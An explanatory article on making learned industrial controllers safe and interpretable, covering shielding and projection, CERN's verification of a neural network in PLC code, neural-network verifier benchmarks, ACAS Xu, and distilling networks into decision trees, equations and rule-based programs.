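Shielding checks each command before it reaches the plant and changes or rejects unsafe ones. During training, the reward can also penalise the controller for proposing unsafe commands, as Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) explains.

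The choice of method affects how well the controller learns. If a shield replaces every opening above 50% with the same command, the training algorithm can't tell whether 55% was a better proposal than 95%. Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems*, argue that masking and shielding slow down training for similar reasons. Their method, LIRL, uses projection to assign jobs to robots and choose how each robot moves. Engineers write the constraints as logical rules, and at every step the software finds an assignment that satisfies them and then the nearest permitted movement.

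In simulation, LIRL never broke a constraint, even early in training. Wan and colleagues trained the same basic algorithm with projection and with masking. Both methods enforced the rules, but projection performed slightly better with 10 jobs and 3 robots (−9.9 against −10.5, where higher is better) and much better with 100 jobs and 5 robots (−31.9 against −67.2).

There is much less evidence from factories. In a pilot at a factory that makes parts for lift doors, LIRL's schedule completed an order of five workpieces in 132.1 seconds, compared with 178.7 seconds for the existing rule-based system, and the robots used 43% less energy. But the old schedule left one of two production lines idle for about a third of the time, so a better set of written rules might also have closed some of the gap.

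LIRL's guarantee covers only the constraints that engineers have written down, and it assumes that at least one permitted action always exists. The guarantee doesn't justify removing safety cages or hardware interlocks while a policy is being refined, though Wan and colleagues suggest it does. Projection ensures that the command is acceptable, but a robot with a faulty drive may not carry it out. The Therac-25 accidents showed the danger of trusting software enough to leave out hardware interlocks.

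A more precise supervisor is also harder to read. The 2.85-metre rung needs one comparison, while a projection for several robots solves an optimisation problem at every step. Engineers can keep the rung as a final check after the projection, but then the projection can give the network extra room only up to the rung's limit.

### Letting the network tune a conventional controller

In another approach, an ordinary PID loop controls the valves, and the learned part only adjusts the loop's settings, known as gains. Electronic Design describes this as one of the most practical industrial uses of reinforcement learning, because it can work with older equipment and preserve existing safety certifications. The article gives no measurements to support this.

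A gain is easy to read. "Open the valve by 40 percentage points for every metre below the target" is a complete rule, and an engineer can see when the learned part changes the 40. A bad gain can still cause trouble. In a much simplified loop, each correction changes the error as follows:

```
next error = (1 − K) × error
```

With a gain K of 0.5, an error of 1 metre shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25. With a gain of 2.5, the same error becomes −1.5, then 2.25, and keeps growing in size. A wrapper rule keeps K between 0 and 1, which guarantees that the error in this loop shrinks every time. Real loops have delays, so engineers must find the safe range for each plant. Even within that range, changing the gains too quickly can upset a loop.

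Learned tuning helps less when the problem is the structure of the conventional controller. The Yokkaichi staff had already failed to automate their two valves with conventional methods and needed a controller that could coordinate them. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) explores a related compromise for chemical plants, in which reinforcement learning improves an operating recipe. It still describes hard constraints as a major challenge for process control.

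### Google's cooling systems and later installations

Yokogawa's claim to a world first applies to chemical plants. Google had let a learned system control the cooling of some data centres by 2018. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use. Local controls checked the system's chosen settings against their own limits before applying them, and operators could return to conventional control at any time. Google reported average savings of about 30%. In 2022, researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane tested reinforcement learning in the cooling systems of two commercial facilities and reported savings of about 9% and 13% compared with conventional automatic control. These processes are too different from the one at Yokkaichi for a direct comparison, but the results are a reason not to expect 40% where a working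 automatic controller already exists.

In February 2023, Yokogawa began selling the FKDPP algorithm for small industrial controllers. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the temperature in an experimental furnace settled in about 10 minutes with FKDPP and about 30 minutes with an automatically tuned PID controller. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan described a trial at a Japanese craft brewery that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. He also described a project with the oil company Aramco in which several learned controllers worked together. These figures again come from the vendor itself.

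Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* (2022) that staff still have to monitor the process from the control room, as they do with PID. The algorithm needs only about 30 learning trials, but Gopalakrishnan said deploying it usually takes one to two years because Yokogawa wants to test it thoroughly before it controls a plant. Some customers have tried to deploy it faster.

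## A neural network inside a PLC: the cooling towers at CERN

The interlocks at Yokkaichi work whatever the learned controller does, so nobody there had to prove anything about its weights. Engineers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, tried to prove properties of the network itself. Their small neural network, written as a PLC program, was designed to control the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's 27-kilometre particle accelerator. *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2023) reports checking that program against six requirements. The network was a preliminary version that the team did not intend to put into service.

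### Why CERN wanted a network

In a cooling tower, hot water sprays down through rising air and collects in a basin. CERN's towers have three modes. In ventilation mode a fan drives the air, in showering mode the fan is off and the air rises by itself, and in bypass mode the water skips the spray. The controller chooses the mode and the fan speed together. It has to keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using as little energy as possible.

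Model predictive control suits this problem. *Model Predictive Control of Induced Draft Cooling Towers*, by Ghawash, Hovd and Schofield, describes a predictive controller designed for a large plant. At every step, a predictive controller uses a mathematical model to predict how the plant would respond to different sequences of actions. It picks the sequence that best meets the control objectives and carries out only the first action. These calculations need more memory and computing power than a PLC usually has, but a network trained to imitate the controller's choices needs far less.

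The CERN network was therefore a copy of a predictive controller, unlike a network that learns by trial and error. Engineers had written that controller's model, cost function and limits, and they could compare the network's choices with the controller's. But the predictive controller calculates each answer afresh, so it contains no rule like "start the fan above 24°C" that somebody could have copied into a rung of ladder logic.

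The network takes three temperatures as inputs, has four hidden layers of eight units each, and outputs a fan speed and a score for each mode. If all the outputs share the same hidden layers, it has 284 parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### The motor network in Structured Text

On the PLC, each layer of CERN's network is a pair of nested loops that multiply inputs by weights, add up the results and replace negative sums with zero. The motor network from the first section is small enough to write without loops. The function SEL turns each on/off signal into 0 or 1:

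```
r     := SEL(Start OR Motor, 0.0, 1.0);
s     := SEL(Stop, 0.0, 1.0);
h1    := MAX(0.0, 1.4*r + 0.9*s - 0.3);
h2    := MAX(0.0, 0.8*r + 1.7*s - 0.6);
total := 8.0*h1 - 9.0*h2 - 4.0;
Motor := total > 0.0;
```

The rung does the same job in one line:

```
Motor := (Start OR Motor) AND NOT Stop;
```

Both programs are valid Structured Text, and they make the same decision for every input. An electrician could easily interpret only the first two lines of the longer one, which just prepare the inputs. To account for a new guard door, the engineer adds `AND GuardClosed` to the rung. The network's weights have no obvious place for the door, so the engineer would have to either retrain the network with a third input or add `AND GuardClosed` to the last line. The second option is a wrapper, and it works because it doesn't change the network.

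Larger networks are even less readable in a PLC language. In *ICSML*, Doumanidis, Rajput and Maniatakos (2022) built a library that runs trained networks in Structured Text on any PLC that follows IEC 61131-3. They wanted to detect attacks on a desalination plant without connecting an extra computer. An engineer trains the network with ordinary software, exports the weights to binary files and rebuilds the layers in the PLC program. The program declares each layer's size, reserves memory, loads the files and runs the network with one call, `Model.evaluate();`.

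Someone reading this program could find out that a layer has 512 units, but not what would make its output change, because the weights are in separate binary files. Anyone who replaced those files would change the network's behaviour without editing the code. A plant that compares its PLC programs with stored copies to guard against attacks like Stuxnet would have to compare the weight files too.

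Running a network this way is also slow. Doumanidis and colleagues compared the library with Google's TensorFlow Lite on a small computer that can act as a PLC, and TensorFlow Lite ran an equivalent network about 20 to 30 times faster. A large network may not finish within one scan, so the library can spread the work over several. A network based on MobileNet, a compact design for recognising images, took 1.17 seconds to produce an output with scans of 90 milliseconds. The water in the previous section's tank could rise by almost 6 centimetres in that time.

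Engineers are still putting networks into PLCs. *Application of the Structured Control Language in Building the Neural Network Based PID Controller* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses Siemens's version of Structured Text. Avoiding extra hardware and keeping the network close to the sensors are good practical reasons to do this, but readability is not.

### Six questions about the cooling network

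Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared three tools. PLCverif, the CERN tool that also checked GSI's safety program, works on the PLC code itself. Z3 is a general solver for logical and numerical constraints, and nnenum is a specialised verifier for neural networks. To use nnenum, the team had to translate the weights by hand and leave out the function that produces the final mode scores. They also had to split the network in two because nnenum accepted only one output, so it couldn't check requirements that involve both the mode and the fan speed. The team tried two other specialised verifiers but couldn't get them to work.

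| Question | Answer | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the network select each mode? | Yes | 4,932 s on average | 454 s on average | Under 1 s |
| Can the fan speed fall in each of four ranges? | Yes | 6,162 s on average | 1,741 s on average | Under 1 s |
| Can the fan speed be outside 60–100% in ventilation mode? | Yes | 2,469 s | 1,049 s | Couldn't check |
| Can the mode change from ventilation when all temperatures rise? | Yes | 144 s | 727 s | Under 1 s |
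| Can a mode's score become negative through overflow? | No | 11 s | Couldn't check | Couldn't check |
| Can a slight change in the inputs change the mode? | Yes | 3,517 s | 2,820 s | Couldn't check |

A "yes" to the first question is good, because a mode that the network never selects would suggest a design error. A "yes" to the last is unsurprising, because any controller with several modes has borders between them that a small change in temperature can cross. Examples of such crossings help engineers see where the borders are. The third and fourth answers point to faults, because the fan should run at between 60% and 100% in ventilation mode, and warmer water or air shouldn't make the controller leave that mode.

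Only the fifth check produced a guarantee, and it concerns the PLC's arithmetic rather than the cooling. That result still shows why it helps to check the code the PLC will run. An overflow comes from the way the PLC represents numbers, and nnenum couldn't have found one in a translated copy that left out that calculation.

A test program could also try every input. At one decimal place, the three temperatures had 51, 41 and 131 possible values, which makes 273,921 combinations. The program ran all of them in 288 seconds and checked every requirement at once, much faster than PLCverif. For inputs rounded to one decimal place, this is as conclusive as a proof, provided the test program calculates as the PLC does. But adding three more temperatures with the same ranges would raise the time from five minutes to about two and a half years.

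Stating the requirements correctly is also difficult. In the assertions that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues published, ventilation is mode 0 in the fan-speed check but mode 2 in the temperature check. The fan-speed assertion also lacks a NOT, so as written it requires the fan to run outside its permitted range. The team may have used correct versions when it ran the tools. It also confirmed a fan-speed counterexample by entering the three temperatures into Siemens's PLC simulator. Simulation can confirm what the network does, but not that an assertion expresses what the engineers meant.

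A later CERN review, *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025), describes the same difficulty. It explains that control engineers, safety engineers and formal verification specialists describe requirements in different languages, which often leads to misunderstandings. It recommends going back and forth between the three groups until the specification is precise. At Hydra-matic, the ladder diagram was both the specification and the program, so electricians didn't have to translate between the two.

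### How a verifier works through a network

A specialised verifier is fast because it uses the structure of a ReLU network. Each hidden unit is either active and passes on its weighted sum, or inactive and outputs zero. Once the state of every unit is known, the network reduces to a simple formula, as the motor network reduced to 4r − 9.1.

Suppose the Stop signal s can now take any value from 0 to 1, perhaps because it comes from an analogue sensor. Nobody is asking the motor to run, so r is 0, and the engineers want to prove that it stays off. The verifier starts by bounding each unit:

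```
h1 = relu(0.9*s - 0.3)    lies between 0 and 0.6
h2 = relu(1.7*s - 0.6)    lies between 0 and 1.1
total = 8*h1 - 9*h2 - 4   is at most 8*0.6 - 9*0 - 4 = 0.8
```

A positive total would start the motor, so these bounds don't prove the property. They are too pessimistic because they combine the highest value of h1 with the lowest value of h2. In fact, h1 reaches 0.6 only when s is 1, and then h2 is 1.1.

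The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases, one with h2 inactive and one with h2 active. The border is where 1.7s − 0.6 equals zero, at s = 0.353.

| State of h2 | Range of s | Formula for the total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 0 to 0.353 | 8 × h1 − 4, with h1 at most 0.018 | −3.86 |
| Active | 0.353 to 1 | −8.1s − 1.0 | −3.86 |

The total is negative in both cases, so the motor stays off for every value of s. This method of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound.

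A verifier also searches for counterexamples, since a single one proves that the network can fail. In the network whose output weight an engineer had raised from 8 to 11, the total is 8.2r − 7.3 when someone is pressing Stop (s = 1). At r = 0.5 the total is −3.2, which is safe, but it increases with r. The search therefore raises r, and at r = 1 the total reaches 0.9, so the motor runs even though someone is pressing Stop. Real networks have many inputs, but a search can follow the slope in the same way.

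The computation can grow exponentially because every undecided unit may double the number of cases. CERN's 32 hidden units have up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations of active and inactive states. For 300 units, the number of combinations has 91 digits. Tight bounds usually rule out most combinations early, as they would have in the motor example if s had been limited to values above 0.5. But nobody can be sure in advance that this will happen for a given network and property.

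### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition with standard networks, properties and time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, or about 94%. This rate may not hold for networks in general, because many contributors deliberately leave out easy problems.

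The number of weights is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. One image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters, but some of its checks allow only one pixel to vary, which leaves few units undecided. Much smaller classifiers can be harder. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 checks across six of them, even though all six were trained to make proofs easier and each check had a limit of 1,000 seconds. On the hardest of the six, it failed to finish 14%.

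Plant controllers often have fewer inputs than image classifiers, which helps verification. One set of problems in the competition tested safety in control tasks with two to six state variables, such as a position and a speed. The networks had between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, more than CERN's. Three of the tools settled all 12 checks, proving six of the properties and finding counterexamples to the other six.

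Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. This happened once with α,β-CROWN and 58 times with nnenum, the tool CERN used in its 2023 study. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no such errors. Two researchers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. One long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is to require every tool to output a proof with its verdict. If a small, separate program could check that proof, engineers wouldn't need to trust the verifier.

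Rounding causes another problem. Verifiers often treat the network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds after every operation, and a PLC may round differently from the computer that ran the check. This matters only when the result is close to the border. With Stop pressed, the original motor network's total is at most −5.1, so rounding errors can't start the motor. If the total were −0.00001, engineers would have to check the PLC's own arithmetic. PLCverif can do that, but Fink and colleagues' review concludes from CERN's experience that such general program checkers can't handle large networks.

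### From one decision to a whole day of cooling

All six of CERN's questions concern only the network. Even if the fan speed always stayed between 60% and 100%, the water could get too hot, because the current fan speed affects the temperatures that the network reads later. Proving that the water stays within its limits also requires a model of the towers.

One method follows every possible temperature through the plant and the network for a fixed number of steps. It usually overestimates the range of possible temperatures a little at each step, and these errors add up, so it rarely works for long periods.

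Another method is to find a quantity that can only move in a safe direction. In the simplified PID loop from the previous section, the size of the error never grows if the gain K is between 0 and 1. Engineers need to check only a single step to know that an error that starts below 1 metre will always stay below 1 metre. For a real plant, they have to find such a quantity, which may depend on many temperatures and flows. A second network can learn a candidate, which a verifier then checks for every state. Fink and colleagues describe this as attractive for temperature control at CERN but still difficult for large networks.

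Their 2025 review mentions the cooling-tower network only as earlier work and doesn't report that it went into service. It also notes that IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, doesn't cover the use of neural networks for safety functions.

CERN has since tried a different arrangement at another cooling plant, which uses chillers instead of towers. Monteiro, Bunijevac and colleagues, in *Energy-Optimal Predictive Controller for Chiller-Based Cooling Plants of Accelerator Facilities* (2025), run the predictive controller itself on a cloud computing service, outside the PLC. It selects the chillers every 30 minutes and adjusts temperature settings every 5 minutes. Neural networks help it predict how the chillers and the equipment they cool will behave, but the actions are chosen by an optimisation that must stay within written limits.

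The PLC keeps its old program as a fallback in case the predictive controller or the connection fails. One rule in that program starts another chiller when the supply water has been above a set temperature for 20 minutes. In simulations of six months between April and October 2024, the predictive controller used about 11% less electricity than the old program. The team planned to run it first in shadow mode, where it would receive live data and suggest actions without carrying them out. This setup is closer to the wrapping at Yokkaichi than to the attempt to prove a network safe inside the PLC.

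CERN has also continued to study the reliability of networks directly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested a network that helps operators align crystals in the LHC. The crystals steer stray particles into an absorber, and the network is used to find the right angle from the signals of two radiation monitors. The software subtracts the average from each stretch of signal and divides by the standard deviation before passing it to the network. This routine step made formal verification difficult because most verifiers don't handle such calculations.

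The team therefore searched for realistic disturbances that would change the network's answer. The search found none for 79% of the 296 test signals, and that share rose to 86% after the team trained the network on disturbed examples. These figures are upper limits on the network's robustness, not proof of it, because a better search might find disturbances that this one missed. Engineers who want proofs later should keep such steps simple from the start. Subtracting a fixed 20 degrees from every temperature, for example, wouldn't have caused this problem.

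### ACAS Xu: from a table to 45 networks

The CERN network replaced a controller that was too demanding for its hardware. Networks served a similar purpose in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used a large lookup table to score the possible turn advisories for each encounter with another aircraft, and researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less memory. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units in six layers, and five outputs, one for each advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. At about 13,000 parameters per network and four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks fit into roughly 2.3 megabytes.

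ACAS Xu thus went from an inspectable table to opaque networks, the opposite of what a plant does when it replaces a network with a ladder program. Nobody could have understood the whole table by reading it, but an engineer could look up an encounter, see the scores and correct one entry without affecting any other. In the networks, changing one weight can alter the advice for many encounters.

Verification made up for part of this loss. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues proposed ten properties for the networks. One is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. These checks originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 within a limit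 of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47.

A quarter of the checks therefore failed, although the networks had learned from a carefully designed table. Each counterexample is a specific encounter, so engineers can look it up in the table to see whether the network copied the advice badly or the table gives the same wrong advice. CERN's engineers could check their network against their predictive controller in the same way. A network trained by trial and error has no such original, so engineers would have to decide what the right answer was.

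Some requirements involve more than one situation. "If all temperatures rise, stay in ventilation mode" compares a cooler state with a warmer one. CERN simplified this requirement by checking only temperatures above one fixed set of values, 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1. The competition's new specification format allows a property to use the same network twice, and the 2026 problems included 50 monotonicity checks on ACAS Xu networks. CERN could now use this format to state its requirement in general form. Still, even a hundred properties can't replace everything that was in the table, because a verifier checks only the properties that someone has specified.

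### Can engineers read the neurons directly?

If people could read a network's units the way they read contacts on a rung, they might notice faults that nobody had thought to check for. Researchers have tried to read language models this way. One difficulty is that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts.

For reading individual units to help with plant controllers, a unit's job would have to correspond to something engineers recognise, such as "the outside air is too warm to cool the water without a fan". That may be less likely in CERN's controller, which has only 32 neurons to divide its work among, than in a language model, which has a huge number. In the motor network, both hidden units respond to the request to run and to the Stop button, so neither has a job of its own. The hand-made version, relu(r − s), does have a clear job, but training didn't produce it.

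Knowing a unit's main job may also not be enough. A technician who bypasses a contact needs to know everything that depends on it, including rare cases. Similarly, a unit that usually signals warm air might also affect the fan speed on cold nights. Engineers could test an explanation of a unit by predicting when it will be active in new conditions, then forcing its output to zero to see if only the expected decisions change. They would have to repeat this work after retraining, because the new network might divide the work among its units differently.

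Engineers could inspect a controller as small as CERN's more easily by looking at its decisions than at its neurons. With three temperatures, they could plot the chosen mode on 41 charts, one for each value of one temperature, with the other two along the axes. A patch of showering mode in the middle of a ventilation area would stand out, even if no written requirement covered it. But if the controller had a fourth temperature with 51 possible values, they would need 2,091 charts.

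## Replacing a trained network with a small program

Charts of a controller's decisions help engineers find mistakes, but the network still runs the plant. With distillation, engineers fit a much simpler policy to the network's decisions and run that instead. The simpler policy is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the level below 2 metres?", that ends in an action. Each question and each final action is a node. A tree is as easy to convert to ladder logic as the motor's table was, with one string of contacts for each path that ends in "open the valve". It is harder to find a tree that is small enough to read and still controls the plant well.

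### Why recordings of the network are not enough

The obvious method is to record the situations the network encounters and what it does in each, then fit a decision tree to those examples. This often fails because a good controller rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovering from it.

Suppose a network keeps the water in a tank between 1.9 and 2.1 metres. In recordings of its operation, the inlet valve is usually open when the outlet pump is running, because the network replaces the water that leaves. A fitting algorithm might produce the rule "open when the pump is running", which agrees with the network nearly every time. But if the pump slows down, the level climbs to 2.7 metres, which the recordings never covered, and the rule still holds the valve open.

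*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a limit on how many mistakes the copy can make. If the copy is wrong in a fraction ε of the situations the original visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes over T decisions, because a single early mistake can take it somewhere unfamiliar, where every later decision may be wrong too. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 decisions, the worst case is 10 mistakes, compared with the 0.1 one might expect from multiplying the two.

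Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), puts the copy in control while it is still bad:

1. Run the network and record each situation with the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to the recordings.
3. Let the tree control the simulated plant, and record the situations it gets into.
4. Label each of those situations with the action the network would have taken.
5. Add them to the earlier examples, fit a new tree to everything, and return to step 3.

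After a set number of rounds, the engineers keep the tree that performs best. For the tank, the rounds might go like this:

| Round | In control | Levels visited | Rule fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network | 1.9–2.1 m | Open when the pump is running |
| 2 | Rule from round 1 | 1.9–2.7 m | Open below 2.1 m |
| 3 | Rule from round 2 | 1.9–2.2 m | Open below 1.95 m, or below 2.05 m if the pump is running |

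The last rule is one line of Structured Text:

```
InletOpen := Level < 1.95 OR (Level < 2.05 AND PumpRunning);
```

With DAgger, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, as long as the original could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. The teacher was a person, and the copy was a simple steering formula. Extra laps by the person didn't help, because the laps were very similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the copy almost never fell off after five rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In a Super Mario game, copies trained only on the teacher's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the teacher always jumped well before reaching one and so never showed how to get away.

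*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) still presents DAgger as the standard improvement on plain copying. To use it in a plant, engineers need a simulator, as they did at Yokkaichi, and they must be able to get the network's output for any situation. If they have only old recordings of a controller, they can't do step 4.

### Giving costly mistakes more weight

A tree with a few dozen nodes can't copy every decision the network makes, so it matters which ones it gets wrong. Suppose the penalty for a wrong valve movement is 0.1 when the tank is at 2 metres and 50 when it is almost full. Out of 1,000 decisions, tree A gets 50 wrong, all near 2 metres, and tree B gets 5 wrong, all when the tank is almost full. B looks ten times better if we count mistakes, but its total penalty is 250, compared with 5 for A.

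Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built this idea into DAgger and called the result VIPER. It gives each recorded situation a weight:

```
weight = expected reward if the network acts now
         − expected reward if the worst action is taken now
```

Both terms assume that the network is in control afterwards. VIPER then samples its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the almost-full tank appears far more often in the data than it did in the simulation.

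On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that won every point, as the original network did. Plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to play that well. The smaller tree still contains 384 questions, while CERN's whole cooling network has 284 parameters. Any one decision passes through at most 16 questions, so a person could retrace it in a few minutes, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees could be smaller for the same performance, so some of the 384 questions may be unnecessary.

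Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that software could verify, and readability was a secondary benefit. For a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver then searched for any starting position from which the tree could lose, and found one with the ball near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers located the bad decision and repaired it much as an engineer adds a contact to a rung, by adding one test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action there. They then proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

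Distillation also copies the original's weaknesses. In another test, a network learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, and both it and the tree earned full marks. But the reward only required the pole to stay up, and neither policy was stable in the engineering sense of settling back to upright. To get a stable tree, the researchers had to distill a conventional controller with a stability guarantee instead.

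For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree earned 96% of the network's reward but needed 9,757 nodes. A technician might well prefer the original network and a good set of tests.

### Forty thousand small policies

These results come from a handful of tasks and one kind of program. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, made a much broader comparison. They took trained networks for 16 tasks and distilled them about 40,000 times into four kinds of policy:

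- linear policies, which give each action a score by adding up weighted inputs and choose the highest;
- ordinary decision trees of 4 to 128 nodes;
- oblique trees of the same sizes, in which each question compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold;
- small networks with two layers of 2 to 16 units each.

To compare such different things, they wrote every policy out as plain Python, with no loops or library calls. One of their linear policies drives a weak car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With p for position and v for velocity, it amounts to this:

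```
left  =  0.969*p - 30.830*v + 0.575
none  = -0.205*p + 22.592*v - 0.630
right = -0.763*p +  8.237*v + 0.054
```

The car takes the action with the highest score. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car rolling right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. Rolling left at the same speed, it gets 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. The rule there is to push in the direction the car is already moving, but most readers would have to try some numbers to find it in the formulas.

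Kohler and colleagues used two measurements in place of human readers. They used the time a computer takes to run one decision to estimate the effort of following that decision, and the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading all of it. Trees were rated easier to follow than networks because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a network could be rated easier to read in full than a tree with a similar number of parameters.

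| Tasks | Policies | Compared with the original networks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 simple control tasks | About 35,000 | Almost always as good |
| 4 simulated robots | About 5,000 | Worse on average |
| 4 Atari games | About 400 | Worse on average |

Although the averages don't show it, fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs in the version tested, and the half-cheetah, which has 17. None solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs. "Solved" is a lower standard than VIPER's perfect play, since an average score of 14 out of 21 was enough in Pong. The Seaquest result is also weak evidence, because the largest trees had a nominal 128 nodes and the Atari games received only 1% of the runs. A larger tree might have solved the game, but it would be hard to read.

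No kind of policy was best on every task. A small network offered the best compromise between reward and simplicity for landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong. Simpler policies didn't always get less reward. In Pong, only policies below a certain complexity solved the game, perhaps because the more complex ones overfitted the training data.

The number of inputs best predicted how complicated a good policy had to be. This finding is rough, since it comes from only 16 tasks, but plant engineers can use it as a first test. A controller that reads three temperatures, like CERN's, is a much better candidate for distillation than one that reads two hundred sensors.

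### Siemens's equations

Engineers can also search for a good formula directly instead of copying a trained network. Hein, Udluft and Runkler developed a method for this at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, described in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017). They had noticed that experts are more willing to use a learned controller if they can understand it.

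A neural network learns from a plant's operating records to predict what the plant will do next, and then serves as a simulator. A program generates up to 1,000 random equations, tests each as a controller in the simulator, and keeps the better ones. It makes new equations by swapping parts between two good ones and by slightly changing their constants, then tests again. This search is called genetic programming because it is modeled on evolution. The plant runs only the resulting equation, not the neural network.

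To keep equations short, the method counts their complexity. A variable, a constant, a plus, a minus and a multiplication cost 1 each, a division costs 2, and an if costs 5. An invented example for a reactor's temperature target, where S is the temperature the operator wants and T is the measured one, would be:

```
target = S + 0.5*(S - T)
```

An equation with three variables, one constant and three operations has a complexity of 7. The search returns the best equation for each level of complexity, so an engineer can decide whether a slightly better result is worth a longer equation.

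Hein and colleagues also used genetic programming to imitate a trained network. This worked less well than the direct search on their three test problems, including a benchmark inspired by real industrial plants. A short equation can't reproduce everything a network does, and plain imitation doesn't distinguish the decisions that matter from those that don't.

In *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor*, Hein and Labisch (2021) applied the method to a simulated reactor in Siemens's control system. The reactor needs heating at first and cooling once the reaction gives off heat, which a PID controller with a constant target handles imperfectly. For safety and acceptance, they kept the PID controller and used an equation to adjust its target. They trained the simulator on 100 batches in which the target changed at a random moment. The best equations cut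 the temperature error by up to 37%.

They also argue that short equations are safer to learn from an imperfect simulator. A network with hundreds of parameters can exploit the simulator's errors and then fail in the real plant. A short equation is less able to do this, and a process engineer can notice when it makes no sense. The argument is plausible, but their evidence comes only from a simulated reactor. A trial on a real one would test it much better.

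### Learning rules without a copy

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 34 works up to 2024 that fit a readable copy to an opaque policy, half of them using decision trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy from the start. Three more recent methods show what learning a readable policy from the start can do.

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, train a network whose structure is already close to a ladder program. Units in the first layer behave like AND, as contacts in series do on a rung, and units in the second layer behave like OR, as strings of contacts in parallel do. They behave this way loosely at first and more strictly as training goes on. After training, software removes the connections that make no difference and rounds every remaining weight to 6 or −6. In the AND layer, a weight of 6 acts as a normally open contact and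 a weight of −6 as a normally closed one.

They tested it in a simulated corridor with three doors. Of 32 training runs, 26 learned to reach the end, and 25 of those yielded working rules. They then changed the task so that the agent had to operate the goal like a door instead of walking onto it. After they edited a few rules by hand, the program completed the new task in the fewest possible steps without retraining. An ordinary network trained on the old task failed at the new one. This is one of the few direct demonstrations that someone can change learned rules and get the intended effect.

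But the rounding sometimes goes wrong. In the run that produced no rules, one action depended on three conditions with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Rounding made the weights equal, so the weakest condition could trigger the action alone, and the program chose two actions at once. In the card game Blackjack, turning the network into rules lowered its share of wins from 42.2% to 40.8%.

*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) addresses a similar problem in programs built from if and else. Some earlier methods train a blend of many possible programs and keep only the most likely one at the end, discarding whatever the others contributed. In a maze for a simulated four-legged robot, discarding them cut the reward from 363 to −506. DiPRL penalizes uncertainty about which program to use, so the blend shrinks to almost a single program during training and little is lost at the end. Its final program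 earned 220 in the same maze.

For the cart and pole, DiPRL found a program with one condition:

```
IF -0.16 - 0.31*Position - 2.1*Velocity
   - 6.6*Angle - 2.3*AngularVelocity > 0
THEN push left ELSE push right
```

If the pole leans right, the angle is positive and the sum tends to be negative, so the cart moves right to get underneath the pole. The next table compares DiPRL's programs with a neural network and with the trees that VIPER made from that network. Higher numbers are better.

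| Task | Network | VIPER | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Spacecraft landing | 283 | 164 | 260 |
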